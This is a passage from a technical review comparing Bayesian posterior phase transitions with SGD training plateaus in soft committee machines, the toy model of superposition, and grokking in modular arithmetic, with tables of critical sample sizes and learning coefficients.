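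With two hidden units, the transition is continuous (second-order). The best state is unspecialized below α ≈ 23.7. Above this value, the specialization Δ = R − S grows from zero as the square root of α − 23.7, where R is a unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and S is its overlap with the others. With three or more units, the transition is first-order, meaning that the best state changes abruptly. As α increases, a specialized state first appears as a separate local minimum of the free energy, then becomes the better of the two. The unspecialized minimum disappears only at a larger α. The table gives the values of α.

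| Network | Specialized state appears | Free energies are equal | Unspecialized minimum disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidal, K = 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Sigmoidal, K = 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Sigmoidal, K large | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |
| ReLU, K large | 2π | 2π | 2π |

Biehl and colleagues attribute the difference between networks with two hidden units and those with more to symmetry, because swapping R and S leaves the free energy unchanged only when K = 2. They checked the theory with Monte Carlo simulations at β = 0.8 and N = 50, for K = 2 and K = 4. The overlaps formed one group below the predicted transition and two above it.

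The last row is for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, found that the transition for these units is continuous for every K. Above the transition, two specialized states compete, one with R > S and one with R < S. Their generalization errors are nearly equal and become equal as K goes to infinity.

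Expanding the free energy for large K shows why the activation function matters so much. Specializing by an amount Δ costs about KΔ²/2 in entropy. For ReLU units it improves the fit term by αKΔ²/4π, which exceeds the cost once α passes 2π, however small Δ is. The sigmoid is an odd function, so this quadratic gain is missing at leading order. What remains is

αΔ²/8π + αKΔ³/24π.

The first part exceeds the entropy loss only above α = 4πK. The second part is negligible at small Δ but substantial at large Δ, so strong specialization can lower the free energy at a much smaller α than slight specialization can. This creates a free-energy barrier between the unspecialized and strongly specialized states, which makes the transition first-order.

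Two recent papers extend the ReLU result. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, cover students of any width, still at high temperature. When the teacher has far fewer units than there are inputs, the transition stays near α = 2π for students narrower than the teacher, equal to it, or much wider. When the number of teacher units is a sizable fraction of the number of inputs, it disappears and the error falls smoothly. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, drop the high-temperature assumption and use the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials for averaging over random training sets. The critical number of examples per weight is

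P/(NK) = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

It falls from 6.9 at β = 1 to 0.57 as the temperature goes to zero. They assume that the replicas are statistically interchangeable with one another, and that the hidden units are too. They say the theory does not address training trajectories.

### Comparing the two descriptions

The equilibrium and online descriptions both have an unspecialized state and a specialized one, because exchanging hidden units doesn't change the output. Biehl and colleagues call the equilibrium transitions the counterparts of the online plateaus. But the two unspecialized states are at different points in parameter space. Online, the student vectors are free to change length, and on the plateau they shrink and coincide. In the equilibrium theory their length is fixed, and with many units they are nearly perpendicular, each combining a small component along the teacher's vectors with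 a large random one. With outputs scaled the same way, these random components give the equilibrium state of a wide network twice the error of the online plateau (1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015 compared with 0.0075). The shared-landscape claim therefore holds here at the level of symmetry, and more exactly only if training and theory treat the lengths of the weights the same way.

Surplus units affect the timing similarly in both cases. At a fixed temperature, the ReLU posterior needs a number of examples proportional to K, since α contains a factor 1/K, and the online plateau also lengthens in proportion to K. The plateau's height depends on K only at equilibrium, where it falls as the student gets wider, until K reaches N, probably because the random components average out over more units.

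The case K = 2 doesn't fit the definition of a Bayesian antecedent well. Training still goes from an unspecialized plateau to a specialized solution, but the Bayesian transition is continuous. The unspecialized state turns into the specialized one, so the two phases never coexist and there is no sample size at which their free energies become equal. One can still call α = 23.7 the antecedent, but then the definition has to cover the disappearance of a phase as well as a change in which phase has the lower free energy.

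### Plateau states on a fixed training set

Online learning differs from the equilibrium theory in two ways, one of which is that it uses new data at every step while the theory concerns a fixed training set. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* (Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, 1998) removed this difference by running SGD on a fixed set.

They first solved the equilibrium theory at any temperature for large K, using the replica method. The transition is again first-order. As β goes to infinity, the error jumps from 0.015 to zero at exactly one example per weight. The unspecialized state remains a local minimum of the free energy at every finite number of examples per weight, and its expected error stays the same.

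The simulations used N = 150 inputs and K = 10 hidden units, giving 1,500 weights, and 7,500 training examples, or five per weight. Each update took a gradient step on one randomly drawn training example, then rescaled every weight vector to its fixed length, as the theory assumes. The learning rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.0. The runs passed through long plateaus, sometimes several in one run, where training error and expected error barely changed. Ahr and colleagues located these plateaus with a heuristic criterion and recorded both errors.

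SGD has no inverse temperature β, so the theory's prediction for a given run cannot be looked up directly. The comparison instead uses the curve that the theory's training error and expected error trace out as β varies. If SGD visits weights with a probability that depends only on their training error, its plateaus should lie on this curve whatever its effective temperature is.

At small learning rates, the plateaus clustered around the predicted unspecialized and specialized branches, with a few in between that Ahr and colleagues attributed to the small size of the network. From a learning rate of about 2, the expected error could be well above the prediction, and near 5 it rose sharply. The overlaps between student vectors shrank as 1/K² at small learning rates, as the theory predicts, but didn't shrink with K at large ones. Among weights with equal training error, fast SGD apparently tends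 to find those with strongly correlated hidden units.

This is good evidence for the shared-landscape claim, because the curve has no parameter fitted to the runs and the theory was derived for a different process. The test is easier to pass on the unspecialized branch, where the predicted expected error is the same at every temperature. It covers only one network size and one number of examples per weight.

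The result is not evidence about which state is more probable under the posterior, because Ahr and colleagues drew the curve from all the solutions of the theory, including the unstable ones. They found no relation between the learning rate and β, and they say the transition can't be expected to occur at the same location under SGD as under the Gibbs distribution. The training set was also fixed, so the more probable state did not change during a run.

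Later work on much wider networks reports a similar pattern. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculate the best achievable error for networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs and whose training set is about as large as the number of weights. With enough data, the optimal student is specialized, but training algorithms can get drawn to worse solutions that the equilibrium theory also predicts. Whether they reach the optimum depends on the teacher, particularly on whether its output weights are discrete. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) locates the transition for one hidden layer by comparing the free energies of the two branches. Below the transition, the free energy hardly depends on the prior over the hidden weights.

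### Starting from the unspecialized state

Runs from random weights begin unspecialized, so a first-order transition can trap them. Past the critical sample size, the specialized state has the lower free energy, but the unspecialized state is still a local minimum. A process that samples the Gibbs distribution by small random moves has to cross the barrier between them. Until it does, it is kinetically trapped, and its error is far above the posterior's.

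The barrier is high in large networks because it grows in proportion to the number of weights. Calculated from the high-temperature free energy for large K, it is about 0.028 per weight at the point where the two states have equal free energy. For the 1,500 weights in Ahr and colleagues' simulations, this would slow the crossing by a factor of roughly e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷.

More data lowers the barrier until it disappears, so a run from random weights would specialize at the value in the last column of the table, not at the critical sample size. That takes 35% more examples than the critical sample size for K = 5 and about 18 times as many for K = 100, since 4πK grows with K while the critical value stays near 69. A run that started specialized would stay specialized below the critical sample size, down to the value in the first column. Physicists call this dependence on the starting point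 hysteresis.

Yet online SGD escapes from the unspecialized state without crossing a barrier, because the barrier in the free energy comes from entropy. Saad and Solla found that the loss has a saddle there, so specialization lowers the loss immediately. In the Gibbs distribution, the volume lost through slight specialization outweighs the improvement in fit, which turns the saddle into a local minimum of the free energy. As β or the number of examples grows, volume matters less and the saddle reappears. If the high-temperature formula also held at low temperatures, the unspecialized minimum in the network of Ahr and colleagues would vanish for β above about 25. A run with a small learning rate has little noise, so it probably corresponds to a higher β than that. It would then linger near a saddle for a time set by its initial asymmetry, without being trapped behind a barrier.

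A barrier in the loss and a barrier made of entropy can thus produce the same flat loss curve. More noise helps a run cross a loss barrier but strengthens an entropic one. Continuous transitions, such as those of ReLU units, have neither barrier, so a slow sampler should follow the posterior fairly closely as the amount of data grows.

### Where SGD and the posterior separate

With noiseless labels, the zero-temperature posterior needs about one example per weight to specialize, while online SGD needs 160 or 1,900 by the estimates above for K = 3.

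In wide networks, the gap grows with size. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, study online SGD when the number of hidden units k is proportional to the number of inputs. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, while its overlaps with individual teacher units remain tiny. Specialization begins after a number of examples of order

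k^r / (log k)^(r−2),

where r is the lowest degree above two that appears when one expands the activation function in Hermite polynomials. It is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. Studies of the optimal Bayesian learner place its transitions at a number of examples proportional to the number of weights, which is of order k². Ignoring constants, SGD therefore needs about (k/log k)^(r−2) times as much data. For k = 1,000, this is about 145 times for tanh and 21,000 times for ReLU. Even when every example is fresh, training time is not a usable stand-in for sample size here, because the conversion factor depends on the width and the activation function.

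Changing the training algorithm distinguishes the two descriptions more clearly, because it doesn't change the posterior. Natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the network's output. Near the symmetric saddle, the student vectors almost coincide, so moving two of them apart in opposite directions barely changes the output. The ordinary gradient in that direction is therefore tiny, and natural gradient descent scales it up.

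Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* (2002), compared ordinary and natural gradient descent for K = M = 2, with a learning rate of 0.01 and initial overlaps of 0.01. They varied the angle κ between the teacher's two vectors. With ordinary gradient descent, the plateau lengthened roughly as κ⁻³ as the vectors became more alike. With natural gradient descent, the error fell exponentially, with almost no plateau at any angle as long as the learning rate was small enough relative to the initial overlaps. The overlaps went from their starting values to the solution without passing near the saddle. Simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed with the theory.

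The critical sample size also depends on the angle. For small κ, the loss at the saddle exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to κ⁴ (an original calculation, from putting the saddle's overlaps into the formula for the error). Because the gain in fit must outweigh the complexity penalty, halving the angle should raise the critical sample size by a factor of about 16, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Halving the angle also makes the plateau of ordinary gradient descent about 8 times longer, but natural gradient descent still has almost no plateau.

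This clear dissociation doesn't refute the antecedent claim, which allows for Bayesian transitions that don't occur in any training run. It does show that a plateau isn't evidence about the posterior unless one also knows something about the optimizer. Vicente and Caticha found a similar effect with a different rule, designed to reduce the error as much as possible with each example. In simulations with 5,000 inputs, it greatly shortened the plateau for K = M = 2. With one teacher unit and two student units, it removed one of the student units almost at once and avoided the long plateau of ordinary gradient descent. The rule uses information that a practical algorithm would not have, such as the current overlaps with the teacher.

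The two descriptions also differ in how fast the error falls after specialization. In online learning with K = M and a small enough learning rate, it falls exponentially to zero. At a fixed temperature, the equilibrium error falls only as 1/(2αβ), where α is now the plain number of examples per weight. Singular learning theory gives the same result, λ/(βP), with λ equal to half the number of weights. Biehl and colleagues noted the contrast in 1998.

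This is probably because the Gibbs distribution stays at the same temperature however well the student fits, while SGD's noise vanishes as a network approaches a perfect fit to its data. The contrast therefore depends partly on the conditions. At zero temperature, the equilibrium theory for sigmoidal units predicts zero error at a finite number of examples. The online decay is also not always exponential. Richert and colleagues found that it slows to 1/t² when surplus student units share a teacher unit. These student units can trade overlaps with almost no change in the output, which leaves nearly flat directions along which the error shrinks slowly.

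## The toy model of superposition

The toy model of superposition seems to be the only neural network in which researchers have mapped both Bayesian transitions, by sampling the posterior at many sample sizes, and SGD transitions, by following training runs. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Chen and colleagues used a version with six inputs and two hidden dimensions, small enough that one can draw its solutions.

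### Six arrows in a plane

The network compresses its input to two numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a matrix with two rows and six columns and b is a list of six biases, so the model has 18 parameters. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each example has one nonzero input, chosen at random from the six, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared distance between x and f(x).

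Each column of W is an arrow in the plane for one input. When input i has size x, output j is ReLU(x · (W_i·W_j) + b_j), so two inputs interfere if their arrows point in similar directions. Four arrows at right angles reproduce four inputs perfectly and lose the other two. Six arrows spaced 60 degrees apart keep all six inputs, but each input leaks into its two neighbours. Negative biases suppress most of this leakage but also remove small inputs. In the best six-arrow solution, the arrows have length 1.32 and the biases are −0.62. An input of size 1 then produces 1.13 at its own output and 0.25 at each neighbour, and an input below about 0.35 gives zero output.

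Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons of this kind, which they call k-gons, are critical points of the loss. They catalogued 18 families for this network. The families differ in how they treat each input, and there are three possibilities:

- The network encodes the input with an arrow at a corner of the polygon.
- It ignores the input, because the bias is so negative that the output is always zero. This costs 1/18, or about 0.056, in loss.
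- It averages the input, meaning that the arrow has zero length and the output is always 1/12, which is the input's mean value. This costs 1/144, or about 0.007, less than ignoring it.

The digit in each label is the polygon's number of corners. Each plus sign stands for an averaged input, and each minus sign for a corner of the square whose input the network ignores. The 4⁺⁺⁻-gon, for example, encodes three inputs, averages two and ignores one, while the plain 4-gon encodes four and ignores two.

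The three families with the lowest loss have exact learning coefficients.

| Critical point | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Each of these values of λ is half the number of constrained directions. Rotating all six arrows together never changes the loss, so 17 of the 18 directions are constrained at the 6-gon and λ is 8.5. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also move without changing the loss, which frees three more directions and lowers λ to 7. The 5⁺-gon averages the sixth input, which fixes that input's bias at 1/12 and its arrow at zero length, so λ is 8.5 again.

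### Sampling the posterior

The posterior should move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as n grows, because the 6-gon has a loss lower by 0.02055 and a λ higher by 1.5. To predict when this happens, Chen and colleagues also needed the difference between the constant terms in the two free energies. They included only the prior's contribution, using a standard normal prior on every parameter. The 6-gon has more and longer arrows, so its prior density is about 16 times lower than the 5-gon's, which adds 2.75 to its free energy. The predicted critical sample size is 601, compared with about 445 without the prior term.

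They tested the prediction with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a method that uses gradients to take long steps through parameter space while still sampling from the posterior. For each n they generated 10 datasets and ran six chains on each from random starting points, which gave 3,000 samples in total after thinning. They sorted the samples by counting the corners of the outline around the arrow tips and the positive biases. Since this can put a sample in the wrong family, they also clustered the samples, using a distance that ignores rotations and the order of the arrows, and inspected the clusters by eye.

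In the six-input model, the most probable phase changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. Below about n = 400, many samples lay too far from any critical point to be sorted reliably into phases. The theory's predictions also held in smaller versions of the model. With five inputs, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, and the 4⁺-gon never dominated, as predicted, although its loss is lower than the 4-gon's. With four inputs, the 4-gon has zero loss and dominated at every n.

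This is good evidence that Bayesian transitions happen at ordinary sample sizes and roughly where the formula predicts. But the test is too imprecise to justify a figure as exact as 601. An error of 1 in the difference between the constants moves the prediction by about 55 examples, and the calculation includes only one part of the constants, the prior density at a single point. The formula also uses the expected loss, while the posterior depends on the actual dataset. By an original calculation for this report, the difference in log-likelihood between a given 5-gon and the 6-gon has a standard deviation of about 4 across datasets of 600 examples, which is enough to move the reversal by a hundred examples or more.

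The same variation probably makes the transition more gradual than the formula implies. By the formula, the 6-gon is about 1,700 times as probable as the 5-gon at n = 1,000, so a set of 3,000 samples should contain about two 5-gons. But the 5-gons still formed a visible cluster in the run that Chen and colleagues inspected.

The setup is also inconsistent. The printed probability model has half the squared error in its exponent, but the loss in the free energy formula omits the factor of one half. If the sampler had used that factor, the predicted transition would be at about n = 1,320. The observed transition fits the loss without the factor, so the sampler presumably used that loss.

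### Training runs

Chen and colleagues trained the network with SGD on 1,000 fixed examples for 4,500 epochs, using batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They started each run at a 4-gon plus a little Gaussian noise because they wanted the runs to pass through critical points with high loss. They used 30 random seeds, and only about a quarter of the runs made any transition. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs at samples from the posterior at n = 100 and trained them for 5,000 epochs.

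In both experiments the loss had plateaus, each matching the loss of a critical point in the catalogue. They also estimated the LLC during training. The estimator starts an SGLD chain at the current parameters, keeps it nearby with a restoring force, and measures the average rise in loss along the chain. In a degenerate region the chain can move far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. At every transition the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose.

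This supports the shared-landscape claim well, since the posterior concentrates around the same polygons that explain the training plateaus. The starting points weaken the evidence about order, because neither experiment began from ordinary random weights. The runs in the second experiment began in regions that the posterior favours when there is little data, which is where the Bayesian sequence starts. This built in some of the movement from simple to complex solutions, but not which polygon came next.

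### Looking for antecedents one at a time

Based on these results, Chen and colleagues proposed that the dynamical transitions encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents, which they called the Bayesian Antecedent Hypothesis.

They observed eight transitions between polygons and, for each, plotted the free energies of the two phases against n to see whether the curves cross. The table repeats the comparison using their losses, prior terms and best estimates of λ. The crossing sizes, which are the values of n where the curves cross, were calculated for this report. The counts are the numbers of inputs the network encodes, averages and ignores.

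| Transition seen in SGD | Encoded / averaged / ignored | Change in λ | Free energies cross at n ≈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 1/2/3 → 2/1/3 | 0.20 | 23 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 2/1/3 → 3/0/3 | 0.90 | 94 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1/1/4 → 2/0/4 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 2/2/2 → 3/1/2 | 0.80 | 82 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 3/1/2 → 4/0/2 | 1.90 | 222 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 3/2/1 → 4/1/1 | 1.66 | 190 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 4/1/1 → 5/0/1 | 1.24 | 237 |
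| 5 → 5⁺ | 5/0/1 → 5/1/0 | 1.50 | 1,590 |

All eight pairs of curves cross, so no transition contradicts the hypothesis, but Chen and colleagues call two transitions inconclusive, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻. The estimated changes in λ for these two are 0.20 and 0.07, well below the standard deviations of the λ estimates, which are 0.8 to 1.0. The crossings come at 23 and 14 examples, where the free energy formula has little meaning. Without the prior term, the curves for 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ would not cross at all. SGD has no such prior, so this crossing seems unlikely to explain anything about a training run.

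The evidence for the other transitions between 4-gons is better but still rough. For 4⁺ → 5, the estimated λ of the 4⁺-gon is 5.8 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Varying this estimate by one standard deviation in either direction gives crossings from about 20 to about 540. Chen and colleagues use a change in λ of 2 for this transition and get a crossing at about 380, or 327 without the prior term.

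### The order of successive transitions

The hypothesis doesn't specify the order of transitions, but Chen and colleagues also derived a test of whether transitions in one run come in the order of their critical sample sizes. Ignoring constants, the critical sample size depends only on the ratio of the change in λ to the fall in loss. If a run goes from α to β and then to γ, and α → β has the smaller critical sample size, then on a plot of loss against λ the line from α to β must be steeper than the line from β to γ, so the curve through the three points flattens out.

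This is the same as requiring that the posterior favour β over both of its neighbours at some sample size. The linear network with unequal input variances does not meet this condition. It learns mode A before mode B, but the line from "neither" to "A only" is shallower than the line from "A only" to "both", so the posterior never favours "A only".

The toy model passes the test. Its three sequences of two or more transitions contain four pairs of successive transitions, and the lines flatten in all four. One of these results is close, since 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ and 4⁺ → 5 have almost equal slopes with the best estimates of λ. In two other pairs, both transitions lower the loss by exactly the same amount, because each turns one averaged input into an encoded one. The result then depends only on whether λ rises more in the second transition, and the differences between the rises are about as large as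 the errors in the estimates. The four passes are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that training time follows sample size.

### Local and global antecedents

The transition from 5 to 5⁺ has an antecedent only in the local sense, and it shows how weak such an antecedent can be. The free energies of the two phases cross at n ≈ 1,590, so the phases swap order in posterior probability, but by then the formula makes the 6-gon more than 100 million times as probable as either of them.

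The crossover is also at a larger n than the 1,000 examples the runs trained on, where the 5-gon is still about 30 times as probable as the 5⁺-gon. So in this case SGD moved towards a phase that is less probable under the posterior on its own training data, for a reduction in loss of 0.007. SGD could have a lower effective temperature than the posterior, which acts like having more data. That would fit a small learning rate, but it means that the number of training examples is not the right n for comparing SGD with the posterior.

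The other seven antecedents also seem to be local, according to another calculation original to this report. With the best estimates for all 18 families in the formula, the most probable phase is first the 4⁻⁻⁻⁻-gon, where the network ignores every input, then 4⁻⁻, 4⁻, 4, 5 and finally 6. None of these phases averages an input, because averaging raises λ, and the reduction in loss is too small to outweigh this until a better polygon has already become more probable. Yet all eight transitions seen in SGD begin or end in a phase that averages at least one input, so none of them would be a global transition of the posterior.

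The estimates are too rough at small n to trust this sequence in detail, and a phase can matter without ever being the most probable. Near n = 260, for example, the 4⁺-gon would hold about a seventh of the posterior. Still, a list of the posterior's most probable phases would not have predicted the path SGD took. This does not refute the hypothesis, which requires only a swap between two phases, regardless of the rest of the posterior.

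### The hexagon that training did not reach

The best-supported Bayesian transition, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, never appeared in training. The dataset had 1,000 examples, well above the predicted critical size of 601, and the NUTS samples at n = 1,000 were mostly 6-gons. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may have a low probability per step. Its absence is the clearest case of kinetic trapping in the model, but it doesn't count against the hypothesis, which allows for Bayesian transitions that never occur in training.

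The loss function suggests that runs get stuck because both the downhill force and the noise vanish in some directions. At a 5-gon that ignores the sixth input, the sixth output is zero for every example, so no batch gives any gradient for the sixth bias, or for the sixth arrow as long as it is short. The same happened in the degenerate valley of the one-parameter model. Consistent with this, the only transition in the table that changes the number of ignored inputs is 5 → 5⁺, which presumably happens when the sixth bias is still close enough to zero for the output to be nonzero occasionally.

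A run that reaches the 5⁺-gon has a different obstacle. The sixth output always fires there, so it receives a gradient, but lengthening the sixth arrow from zero at first raises the loss (an original calculation from the loss formula). The interference with the other five arrows outweighs the better reconstruction of the sixth input. The 6-gon has a lower loss, but the loss would have to rise before the run could reach it.

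The NUTS chains have the same problem when there is more data. At n = 4,000, Chen and colleagues found that most chains started in the 5⁺-gon phase and rarely left it, so the share of 6-gons in the samples depended mostly on where the chains had started. They saw no sign of this at the sample sizes used for the main result. The posterior at n = 4,000 almost certainly favors the 6-gon, because the theory gives it an enormous advantage. But in a larger network, where nobody has a theoretical answer to check against, researchers could easily mistake samples from trapped chains for evidence that the posterior still favors the simpler phase.

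### Learning coefficients at degenerate points

Much of the step-by-step evidence depends on estimates of λ at the 4-gons, and these are the least reliable numbers in the study. Chen and colleagues used one set of SGLD settings throughout the training runs, since they couldn't know in advance which critical point a run would visit. At the most degenerate polygons the estimates came out negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient, because the SGLD chain had left the phase being measured and reached a lower loss elsewhere. The estimates were still in the right order, with lower values at more degenerate points.

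For the free energy comparison they estimated λ more carefully. They chose a separate step size for each group of polygons, ran 10 chains of 10,000 steps at each one, and discarded any chain that spent more than 5% of its samples below the loss of the critical point. The estimates for the 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon are 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0, while the exact values from theory are 7, 8.5 and 8.5. An error of 1 in λ is large when the changes being tested are between 0.07 and 1.9.

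Discarding the chains that escape also changes what the estimate means, because the volume law doesn't define λ at a critical point that isn't a local minimum. The average over the remaining chains is a reasonable measure of local flatness, but nobody has shown that it is the coefficient that belongs in the free energy formula.

A further complication is that the loss is not smooth at the 4-gons. Different outputs switch on or off on different sides, so its curvature depends on the direction of approach. In the four-input model, Chen and colleagues found that the 4-gon has a λ of 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 depending on the side. For the 4-gons with six inputs, they had no theoretical values to check their estimates against.

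*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) avoids the escaping chains. It trains deep linear networks and, at each checkpoint, replaces the training targets with the network's current outputs. The checkpoint is then a global minimum of the new loss, so the sampler cannot find a lower one. Applied to the toy model, this would presumably remove the negative values. But it would measure how many nearby parameters compute the same function, rather than how much posterior probability the region gets on the real data. The calculation of learning coefficients by rank in linear networks made the same substitution and had the same limitation.

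### Later work on the model

Since 2023, research on the toy model has mostly studied either training or the Bayesian posterior. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a theory of why trained networks settle into regular arrangements. It proves that if the features use up all of the network's capacity, they organize into tight frames, which are evenly spread sets of vectors, such as those pointing to the corners of a regular polygon. It also argues that these arrangements are stable fixed points of gradient flow. This extends the theory of training beyond two hidden dimensions, but does not address which arrangement a posterior would favour at a given n.

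*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) maps phases in much larger versions of the model, from partial to full representation of the features. Its phase diagrams show transitions as the model's settings change, with each network measured after the loss has converged. These are therefore neither dynamical transitions nor Bayesian transitions in the sample size.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) comes closest to repeating the SGD experiment. Lakkapragada trained 60 of these networks to test whether free energy differences predict the time between transitions, and called the result inconclusive because it depended on how one detects a transition. The detection method matters for the original study too. Chen and colleagues could identify each plateau from its polygon, which is much safer than looking for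 drops in the loss, but only because somebody had already worked out the critical points.

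## Grokking in modular arithmetic

Networks that learn modular arithmetic reach the better solution long after they have fitted their training data, whereas training runs in the toy model of superposition never reached the hexagon that the posterior preferred. In the usual task, a network receives two whole numbers a and b below a prime p and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Researchers train it on a fixed fraction of the p² possible pairs and test it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reaches nearly 100% while test accuracy stays close to chance. After much more training, test accuracy rises abruptly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues reported this in small transformers in 2022 and named it grokking.

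The usual interpretation is that the network first memorizes the training pairs and later learns the rule. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer that had generalized and found that it represented numbers as waves of a few frequencies and added them with a trigonometric identity.

### A transition in the wrong direction

Grokking doesn't fit the usual pattern, in which a model becomes more complex to fit the data better, because the memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data and the generalizing one seems to be simpler. The training set is fixed, so if the generalizing solution has the lower free energy, the posterior favors it throughout training. A run that memorizes early and generalizes late would then be kinetically trapped in the memorizing solution in the meantime.

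The posterior could still have favored memorizing at a smaller sample size, because the free energy of memorizing grows with every example. As a rough illustration, suppose that networks that haven't learned the rule match each training label only by chance. A fraction p^(−n) of them fits all n labels, so memorizing has a free energy of about n log p, or 4 per example for p = 53. The free energy of the rule doesn't grow with n, so the posterior favors the rule once n is large enough. But this is not a reversal between two fixed phases, since each training set has its own memorizing solutions, and none of them is a minimum of the expected loss.

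### The LLC during grokking

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, found that the estimated LLC of networks that had generalized grows linearly with the modulus p. A commenter couldn't tell from the LLC curve when generalization began, and suspected that the falling training loss explained the curve's rise.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports a clearer pattern in networks with 1,024 hidden units that square their input, trained on 40% of the pairs for p = 53. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined while training accuracy stayed flat and validation accuracy climbed. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of average curvature, peaked at about the same time but rose again after the networks generalized, while the LLC kept falling to a plateau. Higher learning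 rates shortened the delay before generalization and lowered the peak.

The decline is expected if the run moves from a complex solution to a simpler one. However, the LLC estimates are reliable only up to an unknown scale. The networks' weights also change size during training, which can affect estimates from a sampler with a fixed step size without changing the true λ.

The paper's formulas support the picture less well than its measurements do. For these networks, the formulas give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing solution, and about 80,900 for a generalizing solution that uses every hidden unit. The generalizing solution's λ is certain to be below 27,100 only if fewer than about a third of the units do distinct work, yet the measured final LLC grew in proportion to the width. The two estimates are not really comparable, because the one for memorization treats the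 input weights as frozen and the one for generalization counts both layers.

The paper uses λ to determine which solution the posterior favors and treats the timing as dependent on the optimizer. It doesn't equate training time with sample size.

### Testing an Arrhenius law for the delay

Under the Arrhenius law of chemistry and the Eyring–Kramers law, escape time grows exponentially with barrier height divided by temperature. If grokking is an escape from a trap, its delay might grow the same way. Lakkapragada tested a version of this in December 2025 by training 500 networks on 40% of the pairs for p = 53. For each of the 168 networks that grokked, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after grokking, calculated the two free energies, and plotted the log of the delay against their difference.

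The fitted line sloped downwards and had a low R². Lakkapragada calls this consistent with the hypothesis, but the law as printed has an upward slope. In the inconclusive experiment on the toy model of superposition, the slope was upward with one way of detecting transitions and downward with a cruder one. The transition times also fell into three clusters, which Lakkapragada suspects came partly from the detection method.

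Noise in the LLC estimates is one likely reason. With about 1,120 training pairs, log n is about 7, so an error of 1 in either estimate shifts the free energy difference by about 7. The larger problem is that the Arrhenius law concerns the free energy barrier between two states, but Lakkapragada measured the free energy difference between them. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work.

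In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) tested the law in a network designed to have a barrier. In a linear network with three weight matrices and weight decay (a pull on every weight towards zero), "mode learned" and "mode not learned" can both be local minima. They started networks with one of two modes learned and measured the escape time, which is how long the network took to learn the second. At one setting, learning the second mode took about 5,500 epochs, compared with about 10 from random weights. Across five learning rates, with 50 runs at each, the log of the escape time was linear in batch size divided by learning rate, with an R² of 0.991.

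This is good evidence that noise drives the escape, but the barrier theory fits poorly. The slope implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculate from the loss. They attribute the difference to the many directions around the escape path, but in their formula this effect shifts the line without changing its slope. Their loss formula also gives the two states equal loss at a decay strength of about 0.295 (calculated for this report), so at the 0.32 they used, the runs would have been escaping to the state with higher loss. Ersoy and Wiesner did not test modular arithmetic.

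### Grokking as an equilibrium transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, treat grokking as a change in the posterior as the amount of data, the noise or the width varies. They train networks with noisy gradients and weight decay until the weights reach their stationary distribution, which is the posterior for a Gaussian prior and output noise of variance σ².

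Their first network has N hidden units and d inputs, and learns a linear function plus a cubic correction. The theory follows the overlap between each unit's weights and the teacher's, and the control parameter is

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN),

where σ_a² sets the prior variance of the output weights. Below u ≈ 30.2, the overlaps fluctuate around zero. At that value new minima appear near ±1, and a fraction of the units move to them, much as droplets form in a vapor. With more data all the units specialize.

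For 150 inputs, 700 hidden units and 3,000 examples, the formula puts the transition at σ² ≈ 0.18. Rubin and colleagues found it there in ensembles of 200 trained networks, and it became sharper as they scaled the networks up. They varied the noise, but u depends on n/σ², so the formula implies that with 1,500 examples the transition would come at σ² ≈ 0.09. An infinitely wide network would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

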